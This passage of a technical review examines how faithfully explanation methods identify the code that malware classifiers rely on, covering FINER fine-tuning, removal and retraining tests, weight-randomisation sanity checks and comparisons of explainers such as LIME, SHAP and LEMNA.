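*FCGAT* (Someya, Otsubo and Otsuka, 2023) describes a classifier whose attention layer gives every function a weight. It sorted malware into eight categories, such as ransomware and worms, with 95% accuracy. When the researchers kept only the top 1% of functions by weight, about six per program, accuracy was 69.67%. They took this as evidence that a handful of functions can characterise malware, although a program that always answered "trojan" would have scored 67%, because 15,674 of the 23,369 samples were trojans.

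In two samples of the GandCrab ransomware, the attention layer gave the highest weights to the functions for AES encryption and decryption. In one sample, the two had nearly all the weight, at 0.60 and 0.40. In the other, the layer singled out only the encryption function, at 0.033. The decryption function had 0.0084, barely more than the 0.0080 for GetTickCount, which reports how long Windows has been running.

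GandCrab may also be unusual. Someya and colleagues list the eight functions that most often ranked first in ransomware, and none is an encryption function. The most common is CoRegisterMallocSpy, which programmers use to monitor memory allocation. For trojans, the most common top-ranked function came from packed samples that the team had failed to filter out, so the classifier had probably learned to recognise a packer.

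### FINER: functions, combined methods and fine-tuning

FINER, the framework from He and colleagues, works with existing classifiers and is designed to improve both the classifier and its explanations. It scores whole functions and combines the results of up to six attribution methods. For each file, it takes the functions that each method ranks highest, replaces them with code from benign software, and records how far the malicious score falls. The larger the fall, the more weight that method gets in the combined ranking.

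The more unusual step is fine-tuning, or further training, of the classifier itself. Labelling the malicious functions in thousands of training files would take far too long, so He and colleagues use the classifier's own attributions. They make altered copies of training files and attach labels to them:

| Copy | What changes | Label in training |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitised | Benign material replaces the highlighted functions in correctly flagged malware | Benign |
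| Variant | Benign material replaces everything except the highlighted functions in correctly flagged malware | Malicious |
| Counterexample | Benign material replaces either part of a benign file that the classifier wrongly flagged | Benign |

The new training objective adds the errors on these copies to the errors on the original files:

$$L = \ell(X, Y) + \lambda_1\,\ell(X_{\text{san}}, 0) + \lambda_2\,\ell(X_{\text{var}}, 1) + \lambda_3\,\ell(X_{\text{cou}}, 0)$$

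Here $\ell$ is the ordinary classification error, and $X$ and $Y$ are the original files and their labels, where 0 means benign and 1 means malicious. The $\lambda$ values set the weight of each kind of copy.

He et al. applied this to classifiers for Android malware, Windows malware and security flaws in source code. They measured fidelity as the average fall in the classifier's score after they replaced the highest-ranked items. They replaced 25 functions for malware and 10 pieces of source code, such as variable names, for security flaws. These are the results for integrated gradients.

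| Classifier | Fall before fine-tuning | Fall after fine-tuning | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android malware | 0.130 | 0.159 | 22% |
| Windows malware | 0.103 | 0.187 | 82% |
| Security flaws | 0.395 | 0.475 | 20% |

All six attribution methods improved with all three classifiers, by 3% to 82%. Accuracy did not decline, and for Windows malware it rose from 88.8% to 90.4%. With the fine-tuned classifiers, weighting the attribution methods increased the fall by a further 5% to 30% compared with adding their results together.

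The relative gains are large, but the starting values were small. After fine-tuning, replacing the 25 functions that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered the Windows classifier's score by only 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1. He et al. had to replace 350 functions to lower it by about 0.5. Either the classifier relies on evidence spread over much of the program, or the rankings still miss much of that evidence.

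### FINER against labelled functions

He and colleagues also tested whether FINER finds malicious code, using the labelled functions in rbot, pegasus and carbanak. Pegasus and carbanak each consist of several files, so there were 13 in all. For each file they calculated the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives the results for four of the files and the average for all 13, calculated from the published scores.

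| File | Malicious functions | Integrated gradients without FINER | DeepReflect | FINER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rbot | 92 of 440 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| pegasus, "log" | 13 of 81 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| carbanak, "cmd" | 6 of 804 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| carbanak, "bot" | 44 of 999 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Average of 13 files | | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

FINER scored higher than DeepReflect on 11 of the 13 files. In the "log" file from pegasus, which steals login details from Windows' memory, the two functions FINER ranked highest contained the main code for decrypting and copying those details. This is the clearest published case of a classifier's explanation identifying a payload.

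An analyst may still have a lot to read even when the average score is 0.90. In the "bot" file from carbanak, the score is 0.76, which means about 230 harmless functions rank above a typical malicious one.

The average is also fragile, because five of the files contain only one or two malicious functions. For one file with a single malicious function, He and colleagues report that FINER ranked that function 11th and DeepReflect ranked it 41st, yet they give DeepReflect the higher score (0.96, against 0.91 for FINER). The tool that ranks the only malicious function higher must get the higher score, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

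Five malware analysts also compared the two tools' explanations after reading the code, and they chose FINER's every time. This is good evidence that FINER's explanations are useful to analysts, but not that they are faithful.

### Does better fidelity mean reliance on better code?

FINER's fine-tuning might make a classifier rely on malicious code, or it might only make the classifier's existing behaviour easier to explain. We can't tell which from the gains in fidelity, because the training optimises the fidelity measure almost directly. Fidelity is measured by checking whether the score falls when highlighted functions are removed, and the fine-tuning trains the classifier to treat files with their highlighted functions removed as benign.

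Suppose the classifier has flagged the invented ransomware because of start-up code that a certain compiler adds, and the attributions correctly highlight this code. The sanitised copy loses the start-up code but keeps the encryption routine, and is labelled benign for training. The variant copy keeps the start-up code but has benign material in place of the encryption routine, and is labelled malicious. Training on either copy would push the classifier to rely more on the start-up code and less on the encryption routine, making the classifier worse even as its explanations became more faithful.

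However, if the same start-up code is common in benign files, both the original training data and the counterexamples discourage the classifier from relying on it. They would not discourage it from relying on an artefact that occurs only in the malware. Fine-tuning is therefore more likely to help when the classifier already relies partly on malicious code and the artefacts also occur in benign files.

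In one test, the Windows classifier's malicious score rose as He and colleagues removed more of the functions that the attributions ranked highest. They believe that the classifier originally based most of its decisions on artefacts, but poor attributions or the classifier's reaction to the unnatural altered files could also have caused the rise. If He and colleagues are right, the fine-tuning started from attributions that often highlighted the wrong code.

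The comparison with labelled functions is better evidence that something improved, since the labels were not used in training. But FINER both changed the classifier and combined several attribution methods, so the rise in the average from 0.68 to 0.90 could come from either change or from both. A fairer test would apply one attribution method to the same classifier before and after fine-tuning. It would also include a control fine-tuned on randomly chosen functions, to show how much of the gain comes from extra training on altered files. The best test would replace the labelled malicious functions and measure whether the classifier's score falls further after fine-tuning than before.

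In their experiment with WannaCry, Chen and colleagues changed the training files but not the training objective, which suggests a simpler way to influence what a classifier relies on. If a classifier is trained on plenty of ransomware, and on benign programs built with the same compilers and libraries, the code that distinguishes ransomware becomes more useful for classification. This approach doesn't depend on the attributions being right.

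### Language models that cite code

Some newer systems use a language model to explain a verdict in sentences and point to the code that supports it. *AsmRAG* (Karbab, 2026) describes one for Windows programs. The system disassembles a file, removes known library functions, and uses a language model to turn each remaining function into an embedding. It then looks up the most similar functions in a collection drawn from known malware and benign software. It flags a function if its nearest neighbours are mostly malicious, giving closer neighbours more weight.

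The system classifies the file as malicious if the share of flagged functions exceeds a threshold. Karbab reports an F1 score of 96% for this verdict. The system chooses an "anchor function" only after reaching the verdict. This is the flagged function that best matches one from the most likely malware family. A language model then writes an explanation that compares the two functions.

Karbab's example of such an explanation is that a program is malicious because one of its functions matches the encryption routine of a known family. Even if the match is real and the routine is described accurately, this overstates the function's role in the verdict. Suppose a program has 200 functions, 30 of them flagged, and the threshold for a malicious verdict is 10%. The flagged share is 15%. Without the matching function it would be 29 out of 199, or 14.6%, so the verdict would be the same. Every flagged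 function counts equally in this calculation, so a list of all 30 would be a more faithful explanation, though a less readable one.

A flagged function resembles code found in malware, but it may not be malicious, because unrelated programs can share harmless routines. The system therefore tries to remove library functions before it searches for matches. Karbab acknowledges that this filter can also remove malicious code. If malware contains its own encryption routine that closely resembles the AES code in OpenSSL, a widely used library, the system may discard the routine before the search begins. The routine then couldn't affect the verdict, even if it were the most harmful code in the file.

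A language model that reads the code and gives the verdict itself can also make true statements about the code that aren't the reasons for its verdict. An expert can check whether a function the model cites really encrypts files, and MalEval's judges made a similar check. Such checks catch invented evidence, but they can't show what produced the verdict. A model might classify a program as ransomware because its text strings include a ransom demand, then cite the encryption function because analysts expect it to be mentioned. Its description of that function could be accurate even if removing the function wouldn't change the verdict.

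## Does the verdict change when the highlighted code is removed?

The verdict often changes when the highlighted code is removed, but removing random code of the same size can lower the score almost as much. A removal test is the most direct evidence that a classifier relies on a particular part of a file, because it measures an effect that attributions only estimate. The analyst overwrites that part, runs the classifier again and compares the two scores. The edited file doesn't have to run, since a static classifier never executes it.

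### Descriptive accuracy

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019) defines a measure for such tests, descriptive accuracy. It is the score that the classifier still gives its original verdict once the analyst has blanked the $k$ features with the highest attributions:

$$\mathrm{DA}_k(x) = f_c\big(x \mid x_{(1)} = 0, \dots, x_{(k)} = 0\big)$$

Here $f_c$ is the score for the original class $c$, and $x_{(1)}$ to $x_{(k)}$ are the features in order of attribution. A low value is good, despite the name, because it means the explanation found features the classifier needed. Blanking means setting a table column to zero or, in Android code, replacing an instruction with one that does nothing.

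The study calculates the measure for increasing $k$ and takes the area under the curve. An area close to 1 means that the score barely moved. For a classifier that reads the instructions of Android apps, the area was 0.50 when integrated gradients selected the instructions to blank and 0.98 when LEMNA selected them. The first result suggests that the classifier depends heavily on certain instructions, so a score that stays high may mean only that the explanation highlighted the wrong code.

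### Deduction and augmentation tests

Guo and colleagues tested LEMNA by counting labels instead of measuring scores. In their deduction test, they blanked the highlighted features and counted how many inputs kept their original label. In their augmentation test, they copied the highlighted features into a random input from the opposite class and counted how many of these altered inputs took on the label of the input the features came from.

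For the network that locates the starts of functions, blanking five bytes selected by LEMNA, out of up to 200, left no more than 25% of inputs with their original label. Blanking 35 left almost none. For the PDF malware classifier, copying five selected features into a file of the opposite class changed its label in 75% of cases. In both tests, LEMNA's features had much stronger effects than randomly chosen ones.

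Deduction shows whether the features were necessary for the verdict, and augmentation shows whether adding them to another file can produce the same verdict. If either of two encryption routines is enough to trigger a verdict, blanking one won't change the verdict, but copying that routine into a benign file could change the file's label.

The random control makes these results fairly convincing. However, LEMNA also derives its attributions from blanked inputs. If the network reacts strangely to such inputs, the explanation and the deduction test will agree because both reflect that reaction.

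Lu and Thing (2022) ran both tests on another explanation method, *PhilaeX*. It first looks for a small set of features that leaves the classifier undecided, then adds features that push the score back towards the original verdict. It fits a linear formula to these features to calculate the attributions. The tests used two classifiers of PDF files: a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and a support vector machine, which separates the two classes with a boundary. Both classifiers used the same 135 features as in LEMNA's tests.

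In Lu and Thing's deduction test, the features PhilaeX chose changed more labels than those chosen by the researchers' earlier method, MPT Explainer. In their augmentation test, PhilaeX was ahead when they copied only a few features but behind at around 50. They suggest that the joint effect of features becomes stronger as their number grows. Neither test included random features, so we can't tell how many labels any 50 of the 135 would have changed.

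### How much of the drop is specific to the routine?

Suppose a classifier gives the invented ransomware a score of 0.97. An analyst overwrites the 8,000-byte encryption routine, then restores it and overwrites 8,000 bytes of randomly chosen code instead.

| Version of the file | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.97 | |
| Without the encryption routine | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Without 8,000 bytes of random code | 0.60 | 0.37 |

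Only 0.05 of the 0.42 drop is specific to the routine, because removing a stretch of code of the same length in the control produces a drop of 0.37. The full drop is therefore not strong evidence that the classifier relies on the routine.

The verdict alone would be misleading here. If the classifier flags files that score above 0.5, it flags all three versions. With a threshold of 0.58, removing the routine would change the verdict and removing random code would not, although the two scores are only 0.05 apart. A small drop in a score very close to 1 can also be a large effect. A drop from 0.9999 to 0.99 cuts the odds that the file is malicious from 9,999:1 to 99:1.

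Even the 0.05 is uncertain, because it depends on which random code the analyst removed. The analyst could instead remove 100 random blocks, one at a time, and rank the routine's effect among theirs. If 30 of the blocks lower the score at least as much as the routine does, the routine's effect is not unusual. If none do, the evidence that the classifier relies on the routine is much stronger.

The random blocks also have to resemble the routine in everything except its function. They should have the same number of bytes, since larger gaps tend to do more damage, and the same shape. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each bird photograph at random and trained new networks on what was left. Accuracy was 71% when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed one rectangle. In machine code, scattered removal could instead do more damage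 than removing one block, because 8,000 scattered bytes might damage thousands of instructions. Since shape could matter in either direction, the control for a continuous routine should be a single continuous block.

The code removed for comparison should come from the code section and have similar entropy to the highlighted code. A cipher's lookup tables can look more random than ordinary code, so a classifier that responds to random-looking bytes would react to their removal even if it had not recognised encryption.

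The result also depends on what replaces the removed code. Zeros resemble unused space in a file, random bytes resemble packed data, and code from benign programs may itself make the file look harmless. If the malware score drops with only one type of filler, the filler probably caused the drop.

The test needs many files, including benign ones. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* reports that blanking random features often makes a malicious input look benign, while the reverse is rare. This is probably because a malicious verdict depends on a few features, while many different ones can support a benign verdict. A malicious score may therefore fall after almost any removal.

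### Covering whole sections of a file

De Jonge used several of these controls in an experiment on malware images, blacking out the one to five file sections with the highest average heatmap scores for each family. Blacking out only the section ranked highest by SHAP reduced accuracy from 99.93% to 62.92%. With sections ranked by Grad-CAM, accuracy was 76.96% after blacking out one section and 38.55% after two.

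Covering the sections ranked highest by each of the three explanation methods reduced accuracy more than covering random sections, averaged over five runs. Using random noise instead of black pixels gave similar results. De Jonge also covered the lowest-ranked sections, and accuracy stayed above 99.8% with two covered. But covering Grad-CAM's three lowest-ranked sections reduced it to 64.3%, roughly eight points lower than covering three random ones, so Grad-CAM was evidently poor at identifying unimportant sections.

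Those figures also imply that accuracy was still about 72% after three random sections were covered. Covering random sections therefore lowered accuracy by around 28 points, a large part of the drop of 50 or more points from covering the three top-ranked ones.

The random control did not cover the same number of bytes as the highlighted code. The Linux files have 32 kinds of section, and many sections contain only a few bytes, so a random choice would often have covered almost nothing. This is less worrying because section size had little correlation with heatmap score. A control that covered the same number of bytes would show how much of the difference came from size.

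The experiment also doesn't show how much the network relied on .eh_frame, the error-handling section that mostly reflects the compiler. De Jonge covered it together with .rdata and .data, so the result shows only that the network needed something in those three sections. To separate their effects, De Jonge would have had to cover .eh_frame alone, and then the other two without it.

### Blanked files are unlike real files

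A file with code removed is off-distribution, meaning that it is unlike any real file. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how misleading such inputs can be. They took a network that classified 76.68% of photographs correctly and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was still there, but the original network could not handle the altered photographs, so its drop in accuracy was poor evidence that the removed pixels were essential.

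*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar problem in a network that detects security flaws in source code. In one example, removing the 20% of words that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered the score by 72 percentage points, while removing a random 20% lowered it by 88. The paper uses the term "random dominance" for cases like this, where random choice beats the explanation in the test.

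They also ran an automatic detector on a set of small photographs to check how unusual the altered inputs were. It classed as off-distribution 10% of the unaltered photographs, 64% of those without their most important pixels, and 99.99% of those with only the most important pixels left on a black background. Random dominance was milder in security tasks than in image tasks, but it did appear with Android malware.

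### Spare evidence hides reliance

Removing the highlighted code can also make a classifier seem to rely on code less than it does, because the file still contains other evidence for the same verdict.

*A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (Basciano, Farina and Monteleone, 2026) describes a detector that reads a text description of a program, compiled by other software, instead of the program's bytes. The detector classifies a language model's numerical representation of that text. A short version of the description has seven blocks, such as imports, text strings and recognised capabilities. Leaving out any one block made almost no difference to how well the detector ranked malware above benign files. Yet the imports, capabilities, strings and section details each worked nearly as well alone as the full description. An analyst who removed one block at a time might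 therefore wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

Malware images may also contain redundant evidence. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained networks on images from 17 malware families, adding copies of each image with a square hidden. Accuracy was only 0.2 to 2.0 points lower when the squares hid the regions an earlier network relied on most than when they hid random regions. With photographs, the difference was 1.5 to 7.1 points. This is weak evidence of redundancy, because all the networks also trained on the complete images. Each square also covers scattered bytes. The researchers suggest aligning the hidden regions with PE sections and avoiding zero padding, which would improve removal tests too.

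One remedy is to remove parts together as well as separately. Testing every combination is impractical, since a program with 2,000 functions has 1,999,000 pairs alone. Analysts can instead remove groups of functions that they expect to serve the same purpose, such as all the encryption code, or keep one group and remove everything else. Keeping only one group worsens the off-distribution problem, because it produces a file even less like the classifier's training data.

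### The next-best match takes over

The architecture of some networks can make removing code understate how much the verdict relied on it. MalConv uses max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response of each filter. Suppose a filter's response is 5.0 at the encryption routine and 4.8 at a piece of library code. The network passes on 5.0, and a gradient at that point attributes the whole response to the routine. After the analyst removes the routine, the network passes on 4.8. The filter's output falls by only 0.2, the gap between its two strongest responses, even though the routine had supplied all of the original 5.0.

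The location of the new strongest response helps explain the small drop. In this example it is in library code, so the filter probably detects something that code shares with the removed code, rather than encryption itself. If it were in a second encryption routine, the small drop would suggest redundancy, and the analyst could remove that routine too and see whether the response drops sharply.

Max-pooling can also make a classifier look robust when the explanation is poor. The Android classifier with areas of 0.50 and 0.98 uses max-pooling. At any moment, most instructions in an app may have no effect on such a network, because they aren't in any filter's strongest match. If an explanation misses the few instructions that do have an effect, blanking many of the ones it highlights can leave the score unchanged.

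### Retraining, and what it costs

Hooker and colleagues propose retraining to address the problem of off-distribution inputs. They replace the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with filler, train a new network from scratch, and measure its accuracy. The new network has learned that the filler carries no information, so a drop in accuracy is more likely to come from the missing pixels than from unfamiliar inputs.

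Retraining takes a lot of computation. Their experiment required 1,350 training runs to cover three datasets, 18 ways of ranking pixels and five amounts of removal, with five networks for each combination. Retraining also doesn't solve the problem of redundancy, because accuracy may not fall until every copy of a signal has been removed.

Retraining also produces a different network. If an analyst removed the encryption routine from every ransomware file and retrained, the new classifier might do just as well by using ransom notes, even if the original had relied on the routine. If accuracy fell instead, Hooker and colleagues would consider it very likely that the original had used the routine, but this would still be an inference.

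An explanation can also score better in a retraining test without describing the network any better. Song and colleagues blurred or thickened the highlighted regions without consulting the network, so the changes could not have added any information about it, but they improved the explanations' results in 150 of 162 comparisons. After these changes, the test tended to remove solid patches, which damages photographs more than removing scattered pixels. A retraining test therefore needs the same control for shape as a simple removal test.

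He, Chen and colleagues avoid blanked inputs by training a classifier to respond to a known pattern, such as a loop that a program never enters. They then check whether the attributions shift towards the pattern as its influence grows. This needs extra training, and because it tests the explanation method on a modified classifier, it can't show whether the original classifier relied on a payload.

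### Comparing working versions of a program

An analyst who has the source code can avoid leaving holes in the file by building two working versions of the program. One version could replace the encryption routine with an empty function, and a control version could empty a different function of similar length. Because both versions are working programs, the classifier's scores for them should be more meaningful than its scores for a damaged file. But source code is available for only some malware, and the compiler may rearrange other code when one function changes.

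The opposite comparison uses two versions that behave the same way. A large difference between their scores shows that the classifier responds to something other than behaviour. The analyst has to confirm that the behaviour is the same, which can take longer than the test. A small difference proves little, because the edit may not have touched the artefact the classifier relies on.

### Adding content that should not matter

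Analysts can also add material to a file without removing the existing evidence. If irrelevant additions lower a malicious score, missing code can't be the reason. Lu and Thing ran this kind of test on Android apps, because an app can request extra permissions without changing what it does. The extra permissions could still make their classifiers label malicious apps benign. Since they knew which permissions they had added, they could check whether the explanations attributed the benign label to them. For the support vector machine, nearly all of PhilaeX's explanations credited at least 30% of the added permissions.

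Basciano and colleagues reported a larger effect in November 2026. They padded the text descriptions of malicious programs with imports and strings typical of benign software. One version of their detector asks a language model 32 yes-or-no questions about a program's behaviour and combines the answers with decision trees. A second classifies the model's numerical representation of the description, and a third uses both. These are the shares of 111 malicious files that each version detected, at thresholds meant to give false alarms on 1% of benign files.

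| Version | No padding | 5% padding | 25% padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to 32 questions | 78.38% | 63.06% | 41.44% |
| Representation of the description | 88.29% | 63.96% | 50.45% |
| Both | 90.99% | 85.59% | 63.06% |

With 25% padding, just 4.05% of the answers to the 32 questions changed. An analyst who checked only the answers would have missed most of the effect, because an answer can become less certain without changing from yes to no, and many small shifts can together push a file's score below the threshold.

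When the researchers asked the model directly whether each program was malware, none of its verdicts changed. But in the main test, the score from this question detected only 8.82% of malware at its 1% threshold, so the answer had never depended much on the evidence in the description.

The padding removed nothing malicious, so the lost detections suggest that the detector weighs signs of ordinary software against signs of malice. That isn't always a mistake, but the padded descriptions listed imports that the programs did not have. The researchers changed only the descriptions, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the programs themselves contained the same material.

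The 111 files may also be unusual. They are the ones for which the model could answer at every level of padding. This selection probably favours programs with short descriptions. Adding neutral text of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from length alone.

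## Can the explanation method itself be wrong?

An explanation can be wrong even when the software has computed it correctly. Some methods highlight much the same parts of an input whatever the network has learned, and two methods often give contradictory explanations of the same verdict. Removal tests, which delete the highlighted parts of a file to see whether the verdict changes, can expose a bad explanation, but the damage to the file may itself change the verdict. Researchers have therefore developed tests that change something other than the file, such as the network's weights.

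### Scrambling what the network learned

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two such tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). One replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers. This erases what the network had learned, so the explanation of its output should look quite different. If it doesn't, the method was describing something other than what the network had learned, such as the network's design or the input.

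The other test shuffles the labels on the training data and trains a new network until it has memorised them. That network can't have learned any real connection between inputs and labels, so its explanations should also differ from those of a properly trained network.

Adebayo and colleagues ran both tests on image classifiers. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed as they should. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, barely changed when the weights did. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without any training. Such heatmaps look convincing because they trace the outlines of the objects in the picture.

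The results for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the heatmaps. In one example, the shape of a bird was still visible after they had scrambled several blocks of layers. The ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their attributions also stayed close to the original. When they ranked the pixels with plus and minus signs included, the correlation with the original ranking dropped to zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers. Integrated gradients multiplies an average gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline, so the shape of the input remains visible in the heatmap even when the gradients are random.

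### Running the test on a byte classifier

For a network such as MalConv, the procedure could be as follows.

1. Compute attributions for a few hundred files, both malicious and benign.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the attributions again for the same files.
3. Scramble the next layer down as well, and continue until even the byte embeddings are random.
4. At each stage, correlate the new attributions with the originals, with and without their signs, for single bytes and for whole sections or functions.
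5. Repeat the comparison with a network trained on shuffled labels.

The analyst also needs to know how similar two explanations are when both networks have learned the task. They can measure this by training a second network normally from a different random start and comparing its explanations with those of the first.

Padding can make the attributions of a trained and a scrambled network look more alike than they are. Suppose a file fills half of MalConv's input, and the analyst uses integrated gradients with an empty file as the baseline. The padding in the other half equals the baseline, so its attribution is exactly zero for any network. Even if the two networks' attributions in the first half were unrelated noise, ranking positions by absolute attribution would put the padded half at the bottom for both.

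The effect is large. If ranks run from 0 to 1, the padding has an average rank of 0.25 and the file's own bytes have an average of 0.75. That shared gap contributes 1/16 to the variance of the ranks, and the noise among the file's bytes contributes only 1/96. The rank correlation is therefore

$$\frac{1/16}{1/16 + 1/96} = \frac{6}{7} \approx 0.86$$

An analyst might conclude from this that the explanation had ignored the weights. If the signs were kept, the correlation would be about zero. Leaving out the padding avoids the problem.

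Perasso and colleagues found that about half of MalConv's squared attribution falls in the code section. Squaring attributions removes their signs too, so the same test would help to interpret this finding. An analyst could compute the code section's share for an untrained MalConv. If it were also about half, the original result would reflect the files and the network's design more than anything the network had learned.

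### Noise can pass and a good explanation can fail

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that explanations should depend on the weights, but they object to using the test to rank methods. A method that returned new random numbers each time would score extremely well, because its heatmaps before and after scrambling the weights would be unrelated. They proved this for a standard measure of image similarity. Gradients in deep networks often resemble noise, which gives gradient-based methods an advantage on the test.

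They also compared the results with a removal test, which replaced patches of each picture with blurred ones. Guided backpropagation does badly when researchers scramble the model's weights, but it clearly beat integrated gradients in the removal test. An analyst who had discarded it because of the scrambling test would have lost the method that better identified which patches mattered.

A correct explanation can also stay similar after the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to some part of the input, that part can't affect the output, whatever the upper layers do. A faithful explanation will therefore give it a low score both before and after randomisation.

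MalConv is an extreme case because it passes on only each filter's strongest response. Scrambling the layers above the filters doesn't change where those responses occur, so the gradients still lead back to the same few places in the file. The test is informative for MalConv only when it also scrambles the filters and embeddings.

The outcome of a sanity check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) trained separate networks to identify different objects in images containing more than one. Plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label and passed this version of the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the choice of random weights can also affect the outcome.

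The version with several objects could work for malware. An analyst could train two networks on the same files, one to identify each file's family and the other to identify its compiler. If each family contains files from several compilers, a good explainer should highlight different bytes for the two networks.

Scrambling the network's weights is therefore better for ruling out explanation methods than for choosing between them. If a method's output hardly changes when every weight is random, it can't explain what the network learned. But a method that passes this test may still highlight the wrong bytes.

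### Five explainers on Android malware

In *Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (2020), Fan, Wei and colleagues compared five explainers that need only a classifier's outputs. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA give each feature a score. Anchor and LORE produce rules, such as "the app can send text messages and does not load web pages". The main classifier was a random forest of 100 decision trees that used 295 features, such as permissions and calls to Android functions.

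For one app that the forest had flagged, LIME gave the permission to read text messages a positive score, meaning it supported the verdict, and SHAP gave it a negative one. The rules from Anchor and LORE shared no features. Fan and colleagues measured agreement with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared features divided by the total length of the two lists. Two lists of four features with one in common score 2/8, or 0.25. Average agreement among the five explainers was below 0.3 on every dataset.

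They then tested each explainer separately with three measures:

- **Stability** is the average similarity between explanations of the same app for nearly identical classifiers, here forests with 98, 99, 100 and 101 trees.
- **Robustness** is an app's average similarity to apps with the same predicted family, minus its average similarity to all the others.
- **Effectiveness** is the share of apps whose predicted label changes when the researchers alter the highlighted features, for example by changing a permission from present to absent.

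The stability figures below are approximate values over all the datasets. The other columns come from a dataset of 36 malware families and use five features per explanation.

| Explainer | Stability | Similarity within family | Similarity to other families | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | About 0.85 | 0.840 | 0.229 | 0.611 |
| SHAP | About 0.85 | 0.452 | 0.099 | 0.354 |
| Anchor | Below 0.6 | 0.340 | 0.069 | 0.271 |
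| LORE | Below 0.6 | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.154 |
| LEMNA | Below 0.4 | 0.179 | 0.035 | 0.144 |

LORE's rules could even conflict. For one app, the rule for the 99-tree forest required that the app not call the function that sends text messages, but the rule for the 100-tree forest required that it do so.

LIME was also the most effective explainer. Altering enough of the features it chose changed nearly all the predicted labels. On the dataset with the fewest malicious apps, altering five features changed 71% of the labels. LEMNA was the least effective. The comparison favours LIME somewhat, because LIME also calculates its scores by altering features. LORE's rules contained only three or four features on average, so fewer features could be altered.

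When Fan and colleagues repeated the tests with three other types of classifier, including a small neural network, LIME was still the most effective. Its robustness was good only for explanations with fewer than five features.

An explanation can score high on both stability and robustness without reflecting how the classifier works. For example, a lookup table could return a fixed list of features for each malware family, using only the classifier's verdict. Its stability would be close to 1, and its robustness would be 1 if no two lists shared a feature. Of the three measures, only effectiveness checks the highlighted features against the classifier's behaviour.

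### When a family's explanations really do differ

The explainer doesn't always cause low robustness either, as the Android detector DREBIN shows. DREBIN is a linear classifier that adds up the weights of the features it finds in an app, and its explanation lists the five features with the highest weights. These weights are not approximations, because DREBIN uses them to compute the score.

Each malware family is supposed to consist of variants of the same malware. But when researchers rebuilt DREBIN and examined the ten largest families in its original malware collection, the lists of top features were often inconsistent within a family. Basebridge apps mostly shared their top features, while Fakeinst and Opfake apps often did not.

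Two members of a family can contain different features, so a linear classifier can flag them for different reasons. Their explanations would then score lower on the robustness measure, even though the difference between them is real. An analyst who wants to describe how DREBIN recognises a family can't rely on the explanation of one sample.

Cutting the list off at five also causes some of the inconsistency. Each app had between four and more than 100 features that counted towards a malicious verdict. If an app had 100 such features with nearly equal weights, the top five would account for about 5% of the evidence for the verdict, and tiny differences in weight would decide which five appeared.

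### Six methods on four security systems

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* tests explanation methods on four neural networks, including methods that use the networks' internal weights. It tests plain gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP, LEMNA and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the inputs. Two of the networks detect Android malware, one from a table of features and the other from instructions. The other two detect malicious PDF files and security flaws in source code.

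Besides descriptive accuracy, the removal measure, the study uses five criteria. Sparsity is high when most features get scores near zero, which leaves a person little to read. Completeness means that a method gives a usable explanation for every input, and is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients. Stability measures how much the top features overlap when the method runs several times on the same input and network. The other two are speed and robustness, which here means resistance to deliberate manipulation.

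These are the averages over the four systems for the criteria with a single number. Lower is better for descriptive accuracy, and higher is better for sparsity and stability.

| Method | Descriptive accuracy | Sparsity | Stability | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.21 |
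| Gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |

The researchers recommend integrated gradients and LRP, or LIME for analysts who can't access the network's weights. Fan and colleagues also ranked LIME above SHAP and LEMNA. For robustness, the researchers relied on earlier work showing that manipulation can stop explanations from matching the verdicts they are meant to explain.

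Completeness was a serious problem for the methods that learn from altered copies of an input. They need some of those copies to change class, which rarely happens when the input is a benign app. For the Android classifier that uses a table of features, only 31% of benign apps had at least 5% of their copies change class. The study estimates that more than 65% of the whole dataset would get degenerate explanations. For one benign app, SHAP gave every feature a score of zero.

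Gradients, integrated gradients and LRP have perfect stability scores because they involve no random choices, so repeating the calculation has to give the same result. A program that highlighted the first 1,000 bytes of every file would also score 1.000. A low score is more informative than a perfect one. For the network that reads Android instructions, two runs of LIME shared on average only two of their top 50 instructions.

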